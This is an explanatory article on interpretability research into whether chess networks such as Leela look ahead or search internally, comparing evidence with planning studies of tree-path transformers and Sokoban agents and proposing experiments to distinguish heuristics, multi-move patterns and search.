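Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves in a large set of positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The last column below gives the approximate number of shared features implied by this ratio.

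| Positions | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move strongly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| The two moves nearly equal | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues also measured how much removing a feature changed later features. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the change averaged 67.1% within a pathway but only 1.8% between the two. They conclude that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel.

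BT4's policy head scores each move from the final states of the two squares involved, so we would expect mostly separate pathways even if the network rated every move with simple heuristics. "Parallel" therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that the network compares lines of play. Lin and colleagues connect their findings to this design, and they also found that the influential features become concentrated on those two squares in later layers.

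On the other hand, separate pathways don't count against search. A minimax circuit could evaluate White's candidate moves in completely separate branches and combine them only at the end, when it takes the maximum. Search would differ from heuristics in what happens within each branch. The pathway for a move such as Ng6+ would have to divide again into Black's possible replies, and the reply worst for White would have to determine the score. The overlap measurements compare only the player's own moves, so they don't test whether this happens.

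Some of the pathways include the opponent's options. In one position, BT4 finds a difficult knight sacrifice on e5, and the researchers report that its pathway includes a likely queen move in reply. In another, BT4 chooses a check that also prevents the opponent from giving mate, and the pathway includes a feature for that threat. These examples show that BT4 represents what the opponent might do, but not that it considers several replies and assumes the opponent will play the best one.

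### Objections to the look-ahead evidence

Multi-move patterns remain the most serious alternative explanation, and p.b. doubted that these experiments could rule it out. Several details of the experiments affect how strong that objection is.

Removing puzzles that the tiny network could solve was meant to leave those that require look-ahead. But the full network has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could store more patterns, including rare ones with many exceptions. The remaining puzzles are therefore hard for a small network, but they don't necessarily require look-ahead.

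The team also kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because otherwise they would not have known which line to look for. Sandmann and colleagues found similar but somewhat smaller effects in 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so this restriction seems less of a problem than it might. A greater limitation is that all these positions are unusual. Jenner writes in a post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

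**The share of sacrifices.** A sacrifice followed by an obvious capture is the kind of combination that experienced players recognize without calculating. The effects were generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, where the first two plies landed on different squares, unlike a sacrifice and its capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may be specialized for sacrifices, which would fit a set of learned tactical patterns better than a general procedure for looking ahead. However, most of the effects were still present in those 17% of puzzles, with the single weight in L12H12 as the main exception.

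A minimax search would depend heavily on the opponent's replies, but patching the second ply's destination square had little effect when it differed from the first ply's. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the second or fourth ply played a significant direct role.

This may partly reflect what the experiments measured. They recorded how far the probability of the right move fell, but hiding the opponent's best reply from the network should make that move look better, or at least no worse. The replies in these puzzles were also obvious by design. Position B would be a more informative test. If a network rejects the sacrifice Ng6+ there because the queen can block on h5, erasing that information should make it more likely to play the move.

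The closest published experiment to this is the missed mate, where making h7 appear defended reduced the probability of the queen capture to 9.3%. Evidently, a possible reply can count against a move. But the squares a rook defends are visible on the current board, so the network could do this without working through a line.

Leela does seem to represent the opponent's replies. Cruz's probes could predict the destination squares of the second and fourth plies, and Jenner's post mentions an attention head, not included in the paper, that seemed to focus on the opponent's likely moves. The fourth ply was harder to predict than the fifth. We might expect the opposite if Leela worked forward one ply at a time, but a probe's accuracy also depends on how the network stores the information.

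Jenner and colleagues say they studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares lines. They do not claim to have found search, and they say they cannot describe the algorithm Leela uses.

The best reply to the pattern explanation is that the same components work in many different positions. In response to p.b., Jenner pointed mainly to the attention heads. L12H12 connects whichever two squares the first and third plies use, and the rook heads follow rook moves from any square. If Leela had a separate detector for each tactical motif, we wouldn't expect so many of them to depend on one weight in one head, or the same head to respond when a similar sequence comes two plies later.

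This is a strong argument against a collection of narrow, unrelated patterns. It is weaker against patterns built from shared parts, because an attention head mainly moves information from one square to another. Many different detectors could mark h4 as a good square for the rook and all use L12H12 to pass that information to g6, even if they had no common method for working it out.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to find out how the information reaches h4 and whether the process still works for combinations that were not in Leela's training data. None of these experiments controlled what was in that data, and nearly all of the puzzles came from ordinary human games, where most tactical motifs are familiar.

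## How to test a claim that a network plays without search

The claim that a chess network plays without search can mean three different things, and each would take different evidence to refute.

The claim that a network plays without search may mean only that no explicit search runs when the program picks a move. Anyone who has the program's code can check this. DeepMind's player on Lichess doesn't quite qualify, because the program used Stockfish once its position was clearly winning.

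The claim may also mean that no look-ahead happens inside the network. A single well-established case of look-ahead, in any kind of position, would refute this. Confirming it is much harder, because the network might look ahead only in positions that nobody has examined.

The claim may also mean that look-ahead adds little to the network's strength. This could be true even of a network that does look ahead, if it does so only in a few sharp positions. To refute the claim, researchers would have to disable the look-ahead and show that the network then plays much worse over whole games. Anyone who makes this claim should say before the test what counts as little, for example a loss of fewer than 50 Elo points.

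The usual argument that a network does not look ahead is that someone tried to find look-ahead inside it and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same methods detect planning in networks that do plan. Researchers have studied a few such networks in simpler tasks.

### A transformer that finds paths in trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-layer transformer trained to find routes through small branching trees. The input lists the links of a 16-point tree in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root, where the route starts. The network has to name the points on the route one at a time. Only one branch at each fork leads to the goal, so the network has to work out what lies further on to choose correctly. It found the complete route in 99.7% of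 15,000 new trees.

The researchers found that the network works backward from the goal. The first layer combines the two ends of each link. Each later layer moves one link up, so the second layer finds the point just above the goal, the third finds the point above that, and so on for up to five links.

The researchers checked this with causal scrubbing. If the third layer's attention output represents only the point two links above the goal, then replacing it with the output from a different tree that has the same point in the same place should not change the network's answer. When they did this for each layer, the network kept nearly all of its performance on routes of up to five links. This is a stricter test than the patching experiments on Leela, which showed that the information on a square matters but not exactly what that information is.

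For longer routes, the network runs the same procedure from several points at once and joins the pieces. It stores the partial routes at places in the input that are no longer used for anything else. Replacing these stored partial routes had no effect on routes of up to four links and a large effect on routes of more than five. If this procedure isn't enough, the network uses a heuristic that favors neighboring points that aren't dead ends. One small network can therefore contain both a search procedure and a heuristic, and which of them a researcher finds may depend on the examples.

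The task is much easier than chess in that there is no opponent and each point in a tree has only one point above it, so a network working backward has only one path to follow.

### Agents that plan in Sokoban

The Sokoban networks have to choose between routes, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network that later studies examined. It usually has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. It learns from rewards alone and, unlike Leela, keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

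Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little experience and benefit from extra computation time. After 20 million training steps, their network solved 80% of new levels, while a large network without repeated layers solved 14%. After a billion steps, the figures were 99% and 96%. Success rates alone would therefore be weak evidence of whether the two fully trained networks work differently.

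Once Bush and colleagues could read the network's planned routes with probes, they tried to change those plans in levels that offered a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. In the network's internal state, the researchers marked the short route's squares as unused and added the probe's pattern for the first step of the long route. As a control, they did the same with random patterns of similar size.

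| Route the researchers tried to change | Took the long route, depending on layer | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Random patterns succeeded quite often, so the experiment could have been misleading without the control. Bush and colleagues also made the network wait five moves before acting, and the plans their probes decoded kept improving during the wait.

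Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and used harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements correctly more than 90% of the time, even 50 steps ahead. Editing the information it detected changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level as a success. The probe for the player's own movements also predicted fairly well, but editing the information it detected worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. A probe can evidently detect information that has little influence on the network's behavior, or that the edit fails to change properly.

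Making the network wait six steps at the start of a level raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, partly because it stopped pushing the first box too early. The network had also learned to gain time on its own by walking in circles before touching a box. About three-quarters of these early circles disappeared when the researchers made it wait first.

But they did not find a search. They could not decode a value for each plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions a conventional search program had to examine to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best.

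A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a mechanism the same network uses to choose between routes. The researchers inspected the network's channels, which are grids holding one number for each square, instead of training probes. A high number in one channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that represent routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

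The researchers could then follow how a plan develops. Small filters in the network extend each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

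The network compares routes in a sense, though not quite as minimax does. It tends to take shorter routes because they connect sooner. It has no score that falls as a route gets longer, even though each step carried a small penalty in training, so a researcher looking for an explicit score could easily miss the comparison.

### How much a failure to find look-ahead is worth

The two Taufeeque studies show that a competent team can have the right network and good probes and still miss part of the mechanism. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a rough measure of how often this happens. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but withheld the answers and web access. The best system recovered an average of 75.8% of the original findings, but missed the finding that the network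 plans from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. These figures may be too high, since the original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data.

We can work out what such differences imply. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network looks ahead, and that our method never reports look-ahead where there is none. If the method detects 75% of real cases, a failure to find anything lowers the probability to

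(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

If the test detects only 10% of real cases, the probability falls only to 47%. Du and Chung report the share of findings recovered, which isn't the same as a detection rate, so their numbers can't be used directly here. But without some estimate of the detection rate, a negative result is almost impossible to interpret.

### Which of these signs chess researchers have looked for

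| Sign | In the simpler tasks | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read future moves | yes | yes, in Leela on selected puzzles |
| Editing the plan produces a chosen alternative | yes, in Sokoban | not shown by the Leela probe experiments |
| Researchers can trace how the plan arises | yes, in large part | no |
| The network chooses between plans | yes, in Sokoban | some evidence, open to other explanations |
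| Extra computing steps help | yes, in Sokoban | yes, in small networks with repeated layers |

The last sign, a benefit from extra time, can't appear in Leela because its forward passes all have the same length. The best Sokoban parallel is a network without memory that Taufeeque and colleagues also examined. A probe could read future box movements from this network about as well as from the main one. The plan improved from the early to the middle layers of a single pass and didn't improve further on later moves. A network can therefore hold a long plan without benefiting from extra time.

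In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra computation helps chess networks that repeat the same block of layers. They trained the networks on 600,000 easy Lichess puzzles and tested them on 100,000 harder ones. The networks solved more of the harder puzzles when they ran more repetitions than in training. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports a further 4% improvement from changes to the design and training. The improved networks also kept their accuracy as the repetitions increased, while the earlier type became much less accurate after about 70 repetitions.

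These results show that repeated computation can help with chess tactics, but not that the networks used it to follow lines of play. A network could also use it to refine its recognition of a complicated pattern.

### Removing a motif from the value training

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to control the network's training data. In the forum discussion of the look-ahead paper by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. proposed training a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position leads to a forced mate. The researchers would pick a tactical motif, such as the knight sacrifice in position A, and remove it from the mate-prediction examples but keep it in the move examples.

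The network would then learn to play Ng6+ without learning that such positions are forced mates. If it relies on patterns, p.b. expected it to predict few or none of these mates. If it looks ahead, it could follow the moves it already knows, recognize the final position as checkmate and predict the mate. For a fair test, immediate checkmates such as the position after Rh4 should stay in the training data.

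Jenner replied that the two outputs would normally share most of the network, which is the main confound. Training on moves might create an internal feature for "this sacrifice works", and the mate predictor could use that feature without working out the line. Jenner therefore expected a network to succeed on a narrow motif in any case, and thought it might also succeed on a broad one, such as all back-rank mates, if the outputs shared enough computation. Failure would also be ambiguous, because the network might use look-ahead only to choose its move.

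Researchers could reduce the problem by training several versions of the network, varying how much of it the mate predictor shares with the move output. If the predictor succeeds only when the two share almost everything, the more likely explanation is that it reuses a feature learned for choosing moves.

p.b. offered this as a thought experiment and later ran a simpler version, which compared the existing Leela network's moves with its win estimates. Mészáros and colleagues filtered a chess network's training data on a large scale, but they removed unusual sets of pieces and not a tactic, and their network predicted only moves.

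### Changing the goal

A helpmate is a chess problem in which the two sides cooperate to checkmate Black. The pieces move as usual, but Black's best reply is the one that helps White. p.b. suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, which means training the existing network a little further on these problems.

A network with a general procedure for following moves should adapt to helpmates after relatively few examples, and what it learns from short ones should carry over to longer ones. A network that relied on patterns suited to a hostile opponent would need many more examples, because those patterns would be much less useful in helpmates. A network with a built-in minimax search might fall in between, because the search would have to stop selecting the reply that is worst for White.

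The right comparison is hard to find because any trained chess network already represents how pieces move and which squares they attack, which would give it a large advantage over an untrained one. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network mostly for this reason. A better comparison would be a network trained to predict legal moves and attacked squares, but not good moves.

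The Horde games that Mészáros and colleagues ran partly test a changed goal, though without fine-tuning. Their network did better on the side with the new goal, winning 76 of 250 games as Black, who has to capture every white piece, and 31 of 250 as White, who still has to give checkmate. But success under a new goal is informative only if the old habits would fail, and capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so a habit of doing so would be enough to win some of these games.

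### Matched positions

Positions A and B differ only in where the black queen stands, and this changes the result of the sacrifice only on the fourth ply. A large set of such pairs would test whether a network takes account of that ply. Researchers could build one as follows:

1. Start with puzzles in which a forced line wins.
2. Move one piece so that the same line fails at a chosen ply, such as the second, fourth or sixth.
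3. Keep only pairs with the same material and the same first move available, in which a simple rule based on the current board can't detect the difference.
4. Count how often each type of exception occurs in the network's training data.
5. Give the network credit for a pair only if it plays the move where it works and rejects it where it fails.

A network that always sacrificed would get half of the individual positions right but none of the pairs, and simple heuristics would do about as badly. A network with multi-move patterns should succeed when the exception is common in training and fail when it is rare, whatever the ply. If the network looks ahead, its accuracy should depend much more on the ply than on how common the exception is in training.

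The main confound is that deeper exceptions tend to be rarer. An exception on the sixth ply involves more pieces and moves than one on the second, so the training data will usually contain fewer examples of it. To separate depth from rarity, the test set would need both rare early exceptions and common late ones. Moving a piece also changes what else it attacks, so each pair of positions should have several variants.

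The altered boards that Jenner's team used for patching can't be used to measure how often Leela responds to a difference, because the team kept only boards on which Leela's move changed. Razlighi and colleagues did measure responses to single-piece changes, but in an image model much weaker than Leela.

### Editing the opponent's reply

To test whether a network rejects Ng6+ in position B because of the block on h5, researchers could run the network on positions A and B, then rerun it on B with the middle-layer activations for h5 taken from A. If the block is the reason, the sacrifice should become more likely in B, and the reverse swap should make it less likely in A.

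The swap in B would be especially useful because its predicted effect is to make a bad move more attractive. Random damage can easily make a network miss a good move, but it is less likely to make the network choose one particular bad move. The researchers should still compare the swap with erasing a queen move that doesn't stop the mate, which ought to have no effect. They should also measure the moves' raw scores as well as their probabilities.

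Positions with two good replies allow a more specific test. Suppose a sacrifice mates unless Black finds one of two replies, each of which wins for Black. Let +1 be a win for White and −1 a loss:

| Replies erased | Minimax value | Value if each reply simply counts against the move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 |
| One | −1 | 0 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If two replies each refute a sacrifice, erasing one doesn't change the sacrifice's minimax value, because the other still refutes it. A network that adds up warning signs would rate the sacrifice somewhat higher after the erasure.

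The main confound is that a learned pattern with a list of exceptions could behave like minimax here, because any one exception might cancel the sacrifice. To separate the two explanations, a test could use a position where one reply leads to a draw and the other to a loss for White. Erasing the losing reply should raise the minimax value from −1 to 0, while erasing the drawing reply should leave it at −1. A simple list of exceptions wouldn't distinguish between the two replies, although a more detailed pattern might.

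In the closest published edit, Lin and colleagues gave h7 an imaginary defender, but they did not test whether the worst of several replies determines the score.

### Disabling look-ahead for whole games

None of the tests so far measures how much strength look-ahead adds. Researchers would have to remove look-ahead and let the network play to find out. The Sokoban team did something similar when they erased the channels that store routes, but it is harder to know what to remove in Leela.

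The experiment on head L12H12 blocked the information flow from the third ply's square to the first ply's square. The researchers knew both squares because they had the puzzle's solution. In a game, a program would have to identify the squares on every turn, perhaps with the team's probe, or else disable the entire head. It would then play the altered network against the original, along with a control version that has equally large changes to other components.

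The match would need to be long. If about a third of the games are drawn, 1,000 games between roughly equal players give a margin of error of about 18 Elo points, and 10,000 games give about 6.

A large loss in forcing positions and little change elsewhere would suggest that the pathway matters mainly for tactics. But the result could mislead in either direction:

- The components may also carry ordinary positional information, which would make look-ahead seem more valuable than it is.
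- Other components may take over the work, which would make it seem less valuable.
- A network that had never had look-ahead might have learned better heuristics in its place, so removing it afterward exaggerates how much the network needed it.

Further training after the removal would help with the last of these, but it might also rebuild the look-ahead somewhere else in the network. Researchers would have to repeat the internal tests to find out.

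Jenner's team disabled these components and measured the effect on selected puzzles, and that effect can't be converted into Elo. Sandmann and colleagues measured Elo when they had Leela play from its earlier layers, but this removes everything the later layers do.

### Training on static evaluations and on search results

Another approach is to train two otherwise identical networks on the same positions. The labels for one would come from a formula that evaluates the current board without search, and the labels for the other would come from a search. The formula's output never depends on future moves, so representing them would do little to help the first network predict its labels.

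Comparing a network trained on search results with one that wasn't gives the internal tests a baseline. If patching the third ply's square has the same effect in both networks, the effect can't be a reliable sign of look-ahead. If the effect appears only in the network trained on search results, it reflects something that the search labels encourage. That could still be multi-move patterns rather than look-ahead, so the comparison would mainly help to rule out simple heuristics.

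Stockfish's static evaluation would be a poor choice for the labels because it includes a neural network, which may already contain information from earlier searches. A handwritten formula for material and piece activity would avoid this problem but be much easier to learn, so the two networks might differ for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. Adding networks trained on searches of one, two and four plies would show whether signs of look-ahead grow with search depth or appear as soon as the labels become complicated.

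Ruoss and colleagues compared labels from shorter and longer Stockfish searches, but none from static evaluations, and they did not examine the networks' internals.

### Hiding a known search in a network

The most direct way to check the methods is to build a network that runs a shallow chess search, such as a three-ply minimax, and see whether researchers can detect the search. The designers could spread each piece of information across many neurons so that the search isn't obvious from the layout. They could then give researchers the network along with decoys that choose similar moves by recognizing patterns, without telling them which is which.

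The share of hidden searches they found would be the detection rate needed for the calculation above. The share of decoys they mistook for searches would matter just as much, because it would measure how often patterns produce the signs people attribute to look-ahead.

A handmade search might be tidier than one produced by training, and so easier to find. The tree-path and Sokoban networks avoid this problem because they learned their procedures, but their tasks have no opponent. Blind tests on both handmade and trained networks would be more convincing than tests on either kind alone. Du and Chung's experiment comes close to a blind test for Sokoban, and the handwritten endgame networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* could serve as simple chess decoys because they contain no look-ahead.

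### What each explanation predicts

The table leaves out the hidden search, which tests the methods rather than the explanations. The predictions assume that researchers have dealt with the main confounds.

| Test | Simple heuristics | Multi-move patterns | Look-ahead along one line | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a motif from the value training | misses the mates | misses most of the mates | predicts the mates | predicts the mates |
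| Fine-tune on helpmates | learns slowly | learns slowly | learns quickly | learns quickly once it stops expecting hostile replies |
| Matched positions | same move in both | right if the exception is familiar | right up to a certain ply if there is one main reply | right up to a certain ply, even with several replies |
| Erase one of two winning replies | sacrifice becomes more likely | usually still rejects it | depends on which reply is in the line | still rejects it |
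| Disable look-ahead in whole games | no such pathway to disable | loses strength mainly in familiar combinations | loses strength mainly in forced lines | loses strength in many sharp positions |
| Compare static and search labels | few signs of future moves in either network | signs mainly with search labels | signs mainly with search labels | signs of several lines, mainly with search labels |
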